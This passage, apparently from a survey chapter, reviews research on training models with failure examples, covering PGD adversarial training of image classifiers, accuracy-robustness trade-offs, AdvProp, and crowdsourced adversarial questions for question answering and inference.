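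Dreossi and colleagues gave up on a fourth round after more than 50 hours of searching. They treat the growing difficulty of finding failures as an informal sign that the detector had become more trustworthy. The difficulty shows that random search in this renderer was running out of failures, but the renderer draws only 35 roads and can't draw much of what real roads contain. The researchers used only rendered pictures and left photographs of real roads to future work.

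### The most likely failure

Adaptive stress testing keeps the simulator but searches for the most likely failure, one of the testing tasks that Corso and colleagues distinguish. Engineers have used it on collision-avoidance software from the same family as ACAS Xu. At each moment of a simulated run, the search chooses a disturbance, such as an error in a sensor reading or a turn by the other aircraft. The engineer supplies a model of how probable each disturbance is. The search then looks for the run that solves

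$$\max_{a_1,\dots,a_T}\ \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(a_t \mid s_t)\quad\text{subject to the run ending in a failure}$$

where $a_t$ is the disturbance at step $t$, $s_t$ is the state of the simulation, and $p$ is the engineer's probability model. Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying probabilities, so the highest total belongs to the most probable run that ends in a failure. In practice, the search algorithm receives each logarithm as a reward and a large penalty if the run ends safely.

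Suppose two aircraft can come too close in two ways. In the first, one aircraft makes a sharp turn, which has a probability of 1 in 1,000. In the second, five small sensor errors occur in a row, each with a probability of 1 in 10, for a combined probability of 1 in 100,000. The total natural log probabilities are about −6.9 and −11.5, so the search returns the sharp turn.

The most likely single run can still misrepresent the failures as a whole. Suppose the sensor errors can combine in 1,000 ways, each with a probability of 1 in 100,000. Their combined probability is 1 in 100, ten times that of the sharp turn, but each one is less likely than the sharp turn. A training set built from the most likely run would contain only sharp turns.

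Drawing random runs from the same probability model and keeping the failures would produce about ten sensor failures for every sharp turn, which is the right proportion if the model is accurate. Finding each failure would take about 90 simulated runs in this example, though rarer failures would again take far more.

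## Image classifiers trained on perturbed pictures

Researchers who train image classifiers on failure examples start with a labelled photograph, change its pixels slightly, and assume that the label still applies. They rely on this assumption because a photograph has no renderer to supply the correct label and no formal requirement to check the classifier against. Much of this research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, such as horses, ships and frogs, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing.

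### How the attack and the training work

The standard attack is projected gradient descent. It starts from a random point close to the original picture and repeats one step:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\Big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^t,y)\big)\Big)$$

Here $x$ is the original picture, $x^t$ is the altered picture after $t$ steps, and $\alpha$ is the step size. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives the effect on the loss of raising each pixel value slightly, and $\mathrm{sgn}$ keeps only the direction of that effect, up or down. The projection $\Pi$ returns any pixel that has moved too far to the nearest permitted value. (The attack climbs the loss, which is the same as descending its negative.)

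For example, a pixel might have a brightness of 100 on a scale from 0 to 255, with the attack allowed to change it by at most 8. The random start moves it to 103. If a brighter pixel raises the loss, steps of size 2 take it to 105, 107 and then 109, which the projection cuts back to 108. The attack adjusts all 3,072 numbers in the picture at once and recomputes the gradient after every step, because the best direction for one pixel depends on the others.

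Mądry and colleagues put this attack inside the training loop, using these settings for CIFAR-10:

1. Take a batch of training pictures with their labels.
2. Move each picture to a random point within 8 of the original on every pixel.
3. Take seven steps of size 2 against the network as it currently stands.
4. Adjust the network's parameters to lower its loss on the attacked pictures, using the original labels.
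5. Go on to the next batch and attack the updated network from scratch.

The method assumes that a few gradient steps come close to the worst permitted change. To test this, Mądry and colleagues ran the attack on individual pictures, starting from 100,000 random points for each. The attacks produced many different altered pictures, but the classifier's losses on them were very similar, and none was far higher than the rest.

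Training against a weaker attack, the fast gradient sign method, did not work when the permitted change to each picture was large. The method takes a single step of the full permitted size, and the networks overfitted to the narrow set of pictures it produced. They did poorly on clean pictures and had no resistance to projected gradient descent. Some small networks trained against projected gradient descent ended up giving every picture the same label.

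### Accuracy before and after

*Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2019) gives the CIFAR-10 figures side by side. "Attacked" means that projected gradient descent has altered every picture to fool the specific network being tested.

| CIFAR-10 pictures | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Clean test pictures | 95.2% | 87.3% |
| Attacked test pictures | 3.5% | 45.8% |
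| Clean training pictures | 100% | 100% |
| Attacked training pictures | not given | 100% |

The network's accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by about eight percentage points, and it still misclassified more than half of the attacked ones. It classified all of its perturbed training pictures correctly, so the difficulty was in generalizing to new pictures. Handwritten digits were much easier. Mądry and colleagues trained a digit classifier whose accuracy on ordinary pictures fell only from 99.2% to 98.8%, and it classified 89.3% of pictures correctly under the strongest attack they tried.

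Testing a retrained network only on failures found before retraining can make it look more robust than it is. Mądry and colleagues attacked an ordinarily trained copy of their CIFAR-10 network and showed the resulting pictures to the adversarially trained one, which classified 86.0% correctly, almost as many as without any attack. When they searched for new perturbations against the adversarially trained network itself, its accuracy fell to 45.8%. A developer who tested only on known failures would have thought the problem nearly solved.

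Robust classifiers still have lower clean accuracy than ordinarily trained ones. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 published robust classifiers with ordinarily trained networks of the same or a closely related design. The last column shows the average loss in clean accuracy, in percentage points. ImageNet is a much larger collection of photographs, usually sorted into 1,000 classes.

| Pictures and permitted change | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean attacked accuracy | Clean accuracy lost |
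|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, up to 8 per pixel | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 |
| CIFAR-10, small total change | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-100, up to 8 per pixel | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 |
| ImageNet, up to 4 per pixel | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 |

About half of these comparisons use a related design because nobody had published a figure for the exact one. With exact matches only, the loss on CIFAR-100 falls to 14.0 points. The comparison also doesn't match the training data, so the true loss may be larger where a robust model had extra pictures to learn from. The best models do better than these averages. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in the comparison gets 93.6% of clean pictures right and 75.28% of attacked ones, under a standard set of attacks that is tougher than the one Mądry and colleagues used.

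### Features that an attacker can reverse

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) argue in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that some loss of accuracy may be unavoidable, because the features that make a classifier accurate can be the ones an attacker can most easily manipulate. They prove this for an artificial task in which a classifier guesses a label of +1 or −1 from one strong feature, which equals the label 95% of the time, and many weak features, each very slightly correlated with the label.

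Suppose there are 10,000 independent weak features, each a random number with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0.03 in the direction of the label. Each one alone predicts the label barely better than a coin toss. But their average has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so it points to the right label more than 99% of the time, and an ordinary classifier will use it.

If an attacker moves every feature by 0.06, the weak features average 0.03 in the wrong direction, and a classifier that relies on them is wrong more than 99% of the time. The strong feature is either +1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 is too small to change its sign. A classifier that uses only the strong feature gets 95% right with or without the attack.

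No classifier can avoid this conflict. Out of 10,000 unattacked inputs, the strong feature is wrong on about 500. A classifier with 99% accuracy makes at most 100 mistakes, so its answer must match the weak features on at least 400 of those 500. After the attack, the strong feature is right on 9,500 inputs, but the weak features indicate the wrong class. The classifier can't distinguish these inputs from the 500 unattacked ones on which the strong feature was wrong, so its answer again matches the weak features at least 80% of the time, and it gets at most 1,900 of the 9,500 right. If it gets all 1,900 right, it has already used its 100 allowed mistakes and must get the remaining 500 attacked inputs wrong, so its accuracy under attack is at most 19%. More training data would not raise this limit, because it comes from the task itself.

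A similar pattern appears with real pictures, at least in simple cases. Tsipras and colleagues trained linear classifiers on handwritten digits and found that ordinary training gave weight even to pixels only weakly related to the label, while adversarial training ignored pixels whose relation to the label fell below a threshold. They also produced a fairly robust classifier without any attacks, by ordinary training on only the more informative pixels. Its accuracy on clean digits was lower, as their account predicts.

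### Correct labels that make a model worse

Raghunathan and colleagues doubt that this explains the loss on photographs. People recognize a horse before and after a tiny change to its pixels, so an accurate and robust classifier should exist. The network in the table also fitted every clean and attacked training picture, so it had enough capacity for both. They looked for a reason why adversarial training could hurt even under these conditions.

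"Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization" (2019) gives an example in which the correct function is shaped like a staircase. Nearly all inputs are whole numbers, and the correct output is the input rounded to the nearest whole number. A straight line fits almost all of this data, and a learner can find it from a few examples. The perturbed inputs lie slightly to either side of each whole number and must give the same output, so fitting them requires a flat step at every training point. With 40 training examples, the learner fits steps where it has data but predicts poorly in between, so it does worse on ordinary inputs than the straight line. With 25,000 examples, it learns the whole staircase and does better than the line. If the correct function is flat, the perturbed inputs help even when there are few examples.

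*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) reduces the problem to noiseless linear regression, which is simple enough to work by hand. A model multiplies each of two features by a weight and adds the results. The true weights are (1, 0), so the second feature has no effect on the answer. Over ordinary inputs, both features average zero, with variances of 1 and 15. The original training data contain no information about either feature's weight, for example because both features are zero in every training example.

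Many pairs of weights then fit the data perfectly. The learner picks the pair with the smallest sum of squares, known as the minimum-norm fit, which is (0, 0). For any weights $(w_1, w_2)$, the average squared error on ordinary inputs is

$$1\cdot(w_1-1)^2 + 15\cdot(w_2-0)^2$$

so the original model has an error of 1. Now add one training point, (1, 1), with its correct label of 1. The only thing this point establishes is that the two weights add up to 1. The smallest such pair is (1/2, 1/2), and the error becomes 1/4 + 15/4 = 4.

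So one correctly labelled point has quadrupled the ordinary error. It improved the model's weight on the first feature but also put a false weight on the second, which varies much more in ordinary use. If both variances had been 1, the same point would have cut the error to 1/2. The point raises the error only when the second feature's variance is above 3.

The choice of point also matters. The point (1, 0) with label 1 would have given the right weights immediately. Adding (1, −1), also with label 1, after (1, 1) would do the same, because only the weights (1, 0) fit both points. The harm therefore comes from having too few points of an unhelpful kind, and it can disappear as more arrive. In program synthesis, a correct counterexample only rules out wrong candidates. The point (1, 1) also ruled out a wrong candidate, the weights (0, 0), but the learner replaced them with worse ones.

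### Adding ordinary pictures without labels

Raghunathan and colleagues study a remedy called robust self-training. A developer first trains an ordinary model on the labelled data and uses it to label a large number of unlabelled ordinary inputs. The developer then trains a second model on all of this data, including adversarially perturbed versions of the inputs, while keeping its answers on ordinary inputs close to the first model's.

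In the regression example, the second model must still satisfy $w_1 + w_2 = 1$. Among the weights that do, it chooses the pair whose predictions on ordinary inputs differ least from those of the original model, which means minimizing

$$1\cdot w_1^2 + 15\cdot w_2^2$$

Weight on the second feature is now penalized 15 times as heavily as weight on the first, so the best pair is (15/16, 1/16). The error is 1/256 + 15/256 = 1/16, far below the model's initial error of 1 and the error of 4 that the extra point caused.

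The original model predicts 0 for everything, so the labels it supplies are almost all wrong. The benefit comes from the unlabelled inputs, which show how much each feature varies in ordinary use. Raghunathan and colleagues prove that in noise-free linear regression this remedy never raises ordinary error above the original model's.

Neural networks have no such guarantee, but the remedy helped them too. The table gives results on CIFAR-10. The classifiers in the last two rows were trained with 500,000 additional unlabelled pictures.

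| Training | Clean accuracy | Attacked accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Ordinary self-training | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Robust self-training | 91.8% | 58.5% |

Robust self-training recovered more than half of the lost accuracy on unperturbed pictures and improved resistance to attacks by almost 13 points. Its accuracy on unperturbed pictures was still 4.6 points below that of ordinary self-training, which used the same extra pictures without attacks.

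The kind of change mattered too. Raghunathan and colleagues also trained networks on the worst of ten random rotations and shifts of each picture. Accuracy on unaltered pictures rose slightly, from 94.6% to 95.0%, and accuracy under the worst rotations and shifts rose from 0.2% to 73.9%. Tilted and off-centre objects occur in ordinary photographs, so these examples were probably more useful for learning to classify ordinary pictures than fine patterns of pixels were.

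The two explanations make different predictions about more data. Raghunathan and colleagues trained on subsets of CIFAR-10 and found that the loss of clean accuracy shrank as the training set grew. Tsipras and colleagues had reported that adversarial training helped with few examples and began to hurt with more. The two groups' results conflict directly on handwritten digits, where Raghunathan and colleagues found that adversarial training helped at every training set size. They attributed the difference to how they initialized the network. Both patterns could also be part of one curve, since Raghunathan and colleagues mention an independent analysis by Min and colleagues in which, for small perturbations, the gap first widens and then closes as data increases.

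Later results favour the data explanation for a good part of the loss. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained a much larger network on 500 million pictures, most of them made by image generators. It reached 93.68% accuracy on clean pictures and 73.71% on attacked ones. Its clean accuracy was over six points higher than that of Mądry and colleagues' network, though its larger size must account for some of the gain. Ordinary classifiers have meanwhile reached 99.5% on clean pictures, so a gap of nearly six points remains.

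### Separate statistics for attacked pictures

Some researchers have used attacked pictures to raise accuracy on ordinary ones. In *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019) noticed that earlier methods mixed clean and attacked pictures as if they came from one source. They suspected that this caused problems in batch normalization, a common type of layer that rescales each internal signal using its average and spread over the current batch of pictures.

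Suppose a signal averages 2 on clean pictures and 4 on attacked ones. In an even mixture, the layer subtracts the combined average of 3, so the signal reaches the next layer about 1 too low for clean pictures and about 1 too high for attacked ones. AdvProp, a method by Xie and colleagues, keeps separate statistics for each group during training but shares the rest of the network between them. After training, the statistics for attacked pictures are discarded.

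| Network, accuracy on clean ImageNet pictures | Clean pictures only | Clean and attacked, shared statistics | AdvProp |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.7% | 73.5% | 77.1% |
| ResNet-152 | 79.0% | 77.0% | 79.8% |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 84.5% | 85.1% | 85.2% |

In the two ResNets, training on attacked pictures hurt ordinary recognition when they shared statistics with the clean pictures but helped when the two sets had separate statistics. The attacked pictures therefore contained something useful for ordinary recognition. Mixing two distributions can evidently do damage regardless of any flaws in the examples.

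The large EfficientNet gained 0.6 points from plain mixing and only 0.1 more from AdvProp, so separate statistics aren't always necessary. Xie and colleagues attributed this to the model's capacity and to their weaker attacks, which changed pixels by at most 4, compared with 16 in earlier studies. The smallest EfficientNet did best with the weakest attack, which changed pixels by at most 1. With a limit of 4, it was 0.2 points less accurate than with ordinary training, even with separate statistics.

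AdvProp doesn't refute Tsipras and colleagues, because the finished network handles every input with the clean statistics and so can still use features that an attacker could reverse. Xie and colleagues wanted better recognition of ordinary pictures. A defender couldn't switch to the attacked-picture statistics only when under attack, because the defender wouldn't know which pictures had been altered. When Xie and colleagues used those statistics on clean pictures, accuracy fell by 1.9 to 3.4 points. AdvProp also takes far more computation than ordinary training. *Fast AdvProp* (2022) reports that cutting training to 15 passes through the data made AdvProp perform much worse.

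A simpler way to protect ordinary accuracy is to include more clean pictures. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) varied how often training used clean pictures instead of attacked ones. On CIFAR-10, doubling the weight on clean pictures raised the clean accuracy of a small network from 92.08% to 92.77% and that of a larger one from 94.19% to 94.56%. Under attacks that changed each pixel by up to 8, the small network's accuracy rose by 1.4 points but the larger one's fell by 1.6, so no single mixture seems to suit every network.

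### Attacks of other kinds

Adversarial training on small pixel changes partly carries over to other attacks. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) tested networks on six held-out attacks, each tuned to fool the network. The attacks changed a few pixels by a lot, warped the picture, tampered with its JPEG compression, or covered it with fog, snow or a striped texture.

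For each attack, a network's score is its accuracy as a percentage of the best accuracy achieved by training on that attack. A score of 100 means that the network does as well as one trained specifically for the attack. The networks below were trained on pixel changes of increasing size, using 100 of the ImageNet classes.

| Largest pixel change in training | Clean accuracy | Score on pixel changes | Mean score on six unseen attacks |
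|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 1 | 86.2% | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| 2 | 85.5% | 59.8 | 36.9 |
| 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Training with changes of up to 4 tripled the score on unseen attacks and lowered clean accuracy by less than three points. Raising the limit beyond 8 made the networks worse against everything except pixel changes, which they kept getting better at resisting until the limit reached 16. Lower clean accuracy explains some of the decline. But between limits of 4 and 32, clean accuracy fell by about 16% of its value and the score on unseen attacks fell by about 25% of its value, so the networks had probably also specialized in the attack they trained on. A developer who watched only the score on pixel changes would have picked a limit of 16, well above the best limit for unseen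 attacks.

Training on perturbed pictures transferred better to unseen attacks when the limit was on the total change to a picture instead of the change to each pixel. The best network trained this way scored 50.7 on the unseen attacks and had 76.8% accuracy on unperturbed pictures. It still did only about half as well against those attacks as networks trained directly on each one.

### Changes that nobody designed

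Photographs from a different source, or neighbouring frames of a video, are closer to what a classifier meets in use. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 ImageNet models on such pictures. They first had to separate robustness from general quality, because a model that is better on the usual test set is normally better on a new one too. They defined effective robustness as

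$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_2(f) - \beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_1(f)\big)$$

where $\mathrm{acc}_1$ is the accuracy of model $f$ on the usual test set, $\mathrm{acc}_2$ is its accuracy on the new pictures, and $\beta$ gives the accuracy on the new pictures that ordinary models with the same $\mathrm{acc}_1$ typically reach. If ordinary models that score 80% on the usual set tend to score 70% on the new one, a model that scores 80% and 73% has an effective robustness of 3 points.

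One of the new sets was ImageNetV2, which a team including some of the same researchers had collected earlier as a reproduction of the original test set. Among the non-standard models, effective robustness to pixel attacks had a correlation of −0.05 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, so resistance to attacks did not predict how well a model handled new photographs. Ford and colleagues had found that adversarial training helps with random noise, and Taori and colleagues agree. But noise is also an artificial change to pixels, and robustness to it also poorly predicted results on ImageNetV2.

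Results on video were mixed. Taori and colleagues took short runs of frames that look alike to people and scored each model on its worst frame. On one of the two video sets, adversarially trained models scored 6.7 points higher than ordinary models with the same accuracy on the central frame. But the adversarially trained models had lower accuracy to begin with, and those using ResNet-50 still scored 8.5 points lower on the worst frames than an ordinarily trained ResNet-50. On the other video set, they scored only 0.7 points lower.

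Paintings, sculptures and other renditions of familiar objects were an exception. One adversarially trained model did 5.7 points better on these than its normally trained counterpart. An AdvProp model reached 57.8%, the highest accuracy of any model without extra training data. Xie and colleagues note from earlier research that adversarially trained networks rely less on texture and more on shape. This may explain the gains, because a painted dog keeps its shape but not the texture of its fur.

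AdvProp also raised the accuracy of EfficientNet-B7 from 37.7% to 44.7% on ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified. AdvProp's 0.7-point improvement on ordinary ImageNet pictures could account for most of that gain, since Taori and colleagues found that, among strong models, each extra point of accuracy on ordinary pictures goes with at least eight points on ImageNet-A. The gain may therefore be weak evidence that training on artificial failure examples helps with natural ones.

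Training on larger and more varied collections of photographs was the intervention that helped on several natural shifts, but it did not help reliably. The best result on ImageNetV2 came from a model trained with 300 million additional pictures, whose accuracy dropped by 7.5 points instead of the usual 8.6.

### When the label is no longer right

Bartoldson and colleagues checked whether the original labels still fitted pictures altered to fool their best network. The attacks fooled it on 2,629 of the 10,000 test pictures without changing any pixel by more than 8. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 labelled the altered pictures. The researchers counted a picture as valid if two of these four judges chose the original label, or if one person did so with high confidence.

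By that standard, 727 of the pictures were invalid. In 39% of these, most of the people made the same mistake as the network, for example because the attack had given a cat the features of a bird. The rest no longer showed anything clearly. Leaving out the invalid pictures raises the network's accuracy under attack from 73.71% to 79.49%, so they accounted for part of its apparent weakness. The study was small, with three colleagues judging tiny pictures, and blurry originals caused some of their mistakes. However, their accuracy was 25% lower on the altered versions than on the originals.

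This problem may grow as a network improves. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier research which found that attacks on robust networks fool people more easily than attacks on ordinary ones. A robust network ignores faint patterns, so an attack has to alter features that people also use. Adversarial training always attacks the current network, so later rounds may produce more wrong labels than early ones. Bartoldson and colleagues show an example from the weaker attack used in training, in which an altered horse looked partly like a dog but kept the label "horse". They did not count how often this happens.

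Wrong labels also weaken the argument that enough data would eliminate the loss of clean accuracy. Raghunathan and colleagues assume that the changes never alter the right answer, but at a limit of 8 they did for about 7% of the test pictures. If an altered picture of a horse looks like a dog, a network that learns to call it a horse will probably make more mistakes on real dogs, however many pictures it has seen.

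## Text written by people to fool a model

Adversarial data collection means paying people to write inputs that a particular model gets wrong, then training on those inputs. Workers see the model's answer at once, usually earn a bonus for each mistake, and can change tactics before the next attempt. Their sentences can be unlike anything in the model's training data, so the right answer can't be carried over from a slightly different example. The writer supplies the answer, and other people check it. Workers can draw on everything they know about language, but they also have good reason to repeat whatever earns the bonus fastest.

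### Questions about Wikipedia passages

In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (2021), Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues randomly assigned crowdworkers to write questions with or without a model to fool. Each worker read the first 100 words of a Wikipedia article, wrote five questions about it and highlighted the answers in the passage. One group tried to fool BERT and another tried to fool ELECTRA, two language models the researchers had trained on 23,100 existing questions. A third group saw no model. Everyone earned 75 cents for five questions, and workers with a model to fool could double that by earning another 15 cents for each question it got wrong. Because assignment was random, differences between the groups' questions must come from the task and the bonus, not from what kind of person chooses to fool a model.

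The researchers then built three training sets for BERT, matched passage by passage. For example, if three of the five questions about a passage fooled BERT, the fooling set contained those three. The random set contained three of the same five chosen at random, whether or not they had fooled BERT. The ordinary set contained three questions about the same passage by workers who wrote them without seeing a model. Each set had about 11,300 training questions. The researchers built matching sets for ELECTRA in the same way.

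They trained BERT, ELECTRA and a stronger model called RoBERTa ten times on each set. The table shows RoBERTa's exact-match scores, the percentage of its answers that match the reference answer word for word. The three earlier adversarial tests come from Bartolo and colleagues, who had people write questions to fool RoBERTa, BERT or an older system called BiDAF.

| RoBERTa tested on | Trained on fooling questions | Trained on random questions | Trained on ordinary questions |
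|---|---|---|---|
| New questions that fooled BERT | 49.2 | 48.0 | 42.9 |
| New ordinary questions | 67.9 | 72.5 | 74.4 |
| Earlier questions written against RoBERTa | 21.9 | 21.3 | 12.8 |
| Earlier questions written against BERT | 30.2 | 31.3 | 20.0 |
| Earlier questions written against BiDAF | 46.3 | 48.0 | 40.0 |

On the earlier adversarial tests, RoBERTa scored 6 to 10 points higher after training on questions written to fool a model than after training on ordinary ones. (The paper's text gives the range as 6.2 to 9.3, slightly lower than its table.) So the training carried over to trick questions that other people had written against other models. But the gains depended heavily on which model was trained. BERT and ELECTRA gained about two points or less on two of the tests and lost three to five points on the questions written against BiDAF. Training ELECTRA on questions written to fool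 it brought no gain on these tests.

### Twelve outside datasets

Kaushik and colleagues also tested every model on 12 question-answering datasets from other sources, including biomedical articles, news stories, school textbooks and trivia. The models' average exact-match scores across the 12 datasets were as follows.

| Model | Fooling questions | Random questions | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
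| BERT | 23.4 | 30.2 | 33.2 |
| RoBERTa | 38.0 | 42.6 | 43.9 |
| ELECTRA | 29.5 | 34.5 | 35.9 |

Training on ordinary questions gave all three models their best average scores. RoBERTa did worse when trained on fooling questions than on ordinary ones on 11 of the 12 datasets, by as much as ten points on textbook questions and search-engine trivia. The exception was DROP, which requires counting and arithmetic, where fooling questions raised RoBERTa's score from 24.4 to 34.1. People also wrote DROP's questions to defeat a model, so it resembles the adversarial tests in that respect.

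Of the 12 tests, Natural Questions is the closest to the questions a deployed model would get, because people typed its questions into Google. RoBERTa scored 41.6 on it after training on questions written to fool a model, 48.1 after random ones and 47.9 after ordinary ones. The passages in all three training sets came from Natural Questions, which may have made this test more favorable to adversarial data than the others were.

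A developer would rarely train on adversarial questions alone, so the researchers also added each set to the 23,100 original questions.

| RoBERTa's training data | Original test questions | Mean of the 12 outside datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Original questions only | 73.5 | 46.6 |
| Original plus fooling questions | 72.6 | 42.2 |
| Original plus random questions | 72.8 | 47.0 |
| Original plus ordinary questions | 73.0 | 47.7 |

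Adding the fooling questions raised RoBERTa's scores on the earlier adversarial tests by 9 to 12 points and lowered its score on the original test questions by less than one point. But its average on the 12 outside datasets fell by more than four points, and it did worse on 10 of them. A developer who checked only the adversarial tests and the original test set would have missed this decline. The scores for training on the original data alone appear to come from a single run, so small differences from them mean little, but an average drop of more than four points across 12 datasets is probably more than noise.

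### Trying to fool a model and succeeding

The same workers wrote the fooling and random questions, about the same passages and for the same bonus, so comparing those two sets isolates the effect of keeping only questions that fooled the model. Comparing random questions with ordinary ones isolates the effect of the incentive to fool it, whether or not the attempt worked.

Most of the loss came from keeping only the successful attempts. RoBERTa's average score on the outside datasets was 5.9 points lower after training on fooling questions than after training on ordinary ones. With a random sample of all attempts, it was 1.3 points lower, so selecting the successes accounts for the other 4.6. The split is similar for BERT and ELECTRA. RoBERTa did better with the random sample than with the fooling questions on all 12 outside datasets and on two of the three earlier adversarial tests. The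 fooling questions were therefore the worst of the three training sets for general use, and hardly better than the random sample even for resisting other people's attacks.

The difference is surprising because the two sets overlapped so much. On average, 3.3 of the five questions for each training passage fooled BERT, so roughly two thirds of the random questions must have fooled it too. The remaining third, which BERT could already answer, seems to have made most of the difference. The argument that a model learns little from inputs it already handles implies that those questions should have been nearly worthless. They may have kept the model being trained from fitting the quirks of the hard questions, much as extra clean pictures protected ordinary accuracy in some of the image classifiers.

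Wrong answer keys are another possible explanation. If a worker highlights the wrong words and BERT gives the right answer, the question is wrongly counted as fooling the model. Other workers checked only about 20% of the questions, and the researchers discarded all of a writer's questions if at least a fifth of those checked were bad. Some errors must have survived, and they would have been concentrated in the fooling set. Kaushik and colleagues don't report error rates for the three sets, so we don't know how large this effect was.

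### What the workers asked

Workers soon moved away from questions that BERT answered well. The researchers counted opening words in the three BERT validation sets, each of 1,130 questions.

| First word | Fooling | Random | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|
| What | 587 | 492 | 416 |
| Who | 159 | 182 | 220 |
| When | 50 | 103 | 148 |

Questions about dates were about a third as common in the fooling set as in the ordinary one. The random set falls in between, which suggests that workers wrote fewer date questions when they had a model to fool, and that the ones they did write fooled it less often. In samples of 100 questions from each set, 11 fooling, 18 random and 7 ordinary questions needed numerical reasoning, which fits the gain on DROP. When the model was ELECTRA, date questions again became rarer, but numerical ones were about equally common in all three samples. The skew in question types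 therefore reflects the weaknesses of the particular model. A training set built from BERT's failures will contain few date questions even if the next model is bad at answering them.

Some workers looked for shortcuts. Although the instructions forbade questions about the structure of the passage, one worker asked which number was one digit below the largest number in it. The checkers removed most such questions. Kaushik and colleagues suggest, but did not test, giving workers an existing question to edit instead of a blank page, which would keep the subject matter closer to ordinary questions.

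The bonus did little to make the questions harder. Before any retraining, BERT's answers exactly matched the reference on 32.5% of the ordinary questions and 29.6% of the random ones. "Ordinary" here means that a paid worker wrote the question without watching a model, not necessarily that the question was easy or typical of users.

### Twenty rounds on ten passages

Kaushik and colleagues collected one round of questions against fixed models. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) asked what would happen if developers continued for more rounds. Their task was natural language inference, deciding whether a passage implies a given sentence. For a passage about the physics of sound, one worker wrote that parts of animals' bodies can produce sound, which the passage does imply.

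To fit many rounds into a short project, the researchers used only ten passages, taken from old books on Project Gutenberg. They ran three collections in parallel, with different workers in each. In the first, workers saw no model. In the second, they tried to fool a fixed model. In the third, they tried to fool a model that the researchers retrained after every round on everything collected so far, which is adversarial training with people searching for the failures. Each collection ran for 20 rounds of 550 sentences, at about a day per round. Three other workers labelled each sentence, and two more labelled it if those three disagreed. The researchers kept a sentence only if the first three agreed or if four of the five did, which left between 6,900 and 7,700 sentences in each collection.

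Eight specialists, three of them from the research team, wrote 1,000 test sentences about the same ten passages without using a model. After removing 21 sentences because too many people disagreed with the intended label, the researchers estimated human accuracy at 93.2%.

For the first four rounds, the model trained on ordinary sentences was the most accurate. Its accuracy then levelled off while the other two kept improving. By round 20, the model trained on sentences written to fool an updated model had reached 84.4% accuracy, with 153 mistakes on the 979 test sentences. That was 26% fewer mistakes than the model trained on ordinary sentences, which therefore made about 206 and was about 79% accurate. The model trained on sentences written to fool the fixed model scored in between, and all three differences were statistically significant.

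Each adversarial sentence cost about twice as much as an ordinary one, because workers took longer to write and check it. With the same budget, the ordinary collection could have had nearly 14,000 sentences instead of 7,700. Wallace and colleagues still consider the adversarial data better value, and the flattening curve supports this view. However, they didn't collect the extra ordinary sentences to test it.

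The data also helped ALBERT, a newer model that nobody had tried to fool. Its accuracy on the test was 69.1% before training on any of the collected sentences. It reached 83.1% with ordinary sentences, 84.6% with sentences written to fool a fixed model, and 85.8% with sentences written to fool an updated one. Updating the model gave a 2.7-point advantage over ordinary collection, roughly half the advantage for RoBERTa, the model the workers had been attacking, so some of the benefit was specific to RoBERTa's weaknesses.

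### Rounds, diversity or passages

Kaushik and colleagues found that training on adversarial data hurt performance on outside tests, while Wallace and colleagues found that it helped on a test with no adversary. Wallace and colleagues expected the number of rounds to explain the difference. Ordinary data was ahead in their first four rounds, which resembles the earlier result. But adversarial data collected against a fixed model also overtook ordinary data by round 20, so retraining the model between rounds can't be the whole explanation. The amount of data per passage may matter more. Kaushik and colleagues had about three training questions for each passage, and Wallace and colleagues ended with about 700.

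Diversity explains at most part of the result. These are some of the figures Wallace and colleagues give for their three collections, after cutting the collections to equal size.

| | No model | Fixed model | Updated model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different two-word sequences | 23,300 | 24,800 | 25,600 |
| Similarity of each sentence to its nearest neighbour | 41.2 | 41.9 | 39.5 |
| Average length in words | 10.1 | 10.9 | 12.1 |
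| Accuracy of a model that never sees the passage | 75.4% | 69.3% | 69.7% |

Sentences written against the updated model were the most varied, and their grammar became more complex with each round. Sentences written against the fixed model were slightly more alike than the ordinary ones by the similarity measure, but they still trained a better model. Both adversarial collections scored lower than the ordinary one on the last row, which measures how well a model can guess the label from the sentence alone. A high score means the sentences contain giveaways, such as words that workers favour when writing something false, and a model that learns these can rely less on the passage. Having fewer giveaways seems a likelier cause of the long-run advantage than variety does, though Wallace and colleagues didn't separate the two experimentally.

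The use of ten passages best explains why the studies seem to disagree. The specialists wrote about the same passages as the workers, so the test measured how well each collection covered those ten texts. When Wallace and colleagues tried their three final models on two outside datasets, HANS and part of MNLI, the models were about as accurate as each other and as the model they had started from. Given enough sentences, adversarial writing covered the ten passages more thoroughly, but neither study found a general benefit on other material.

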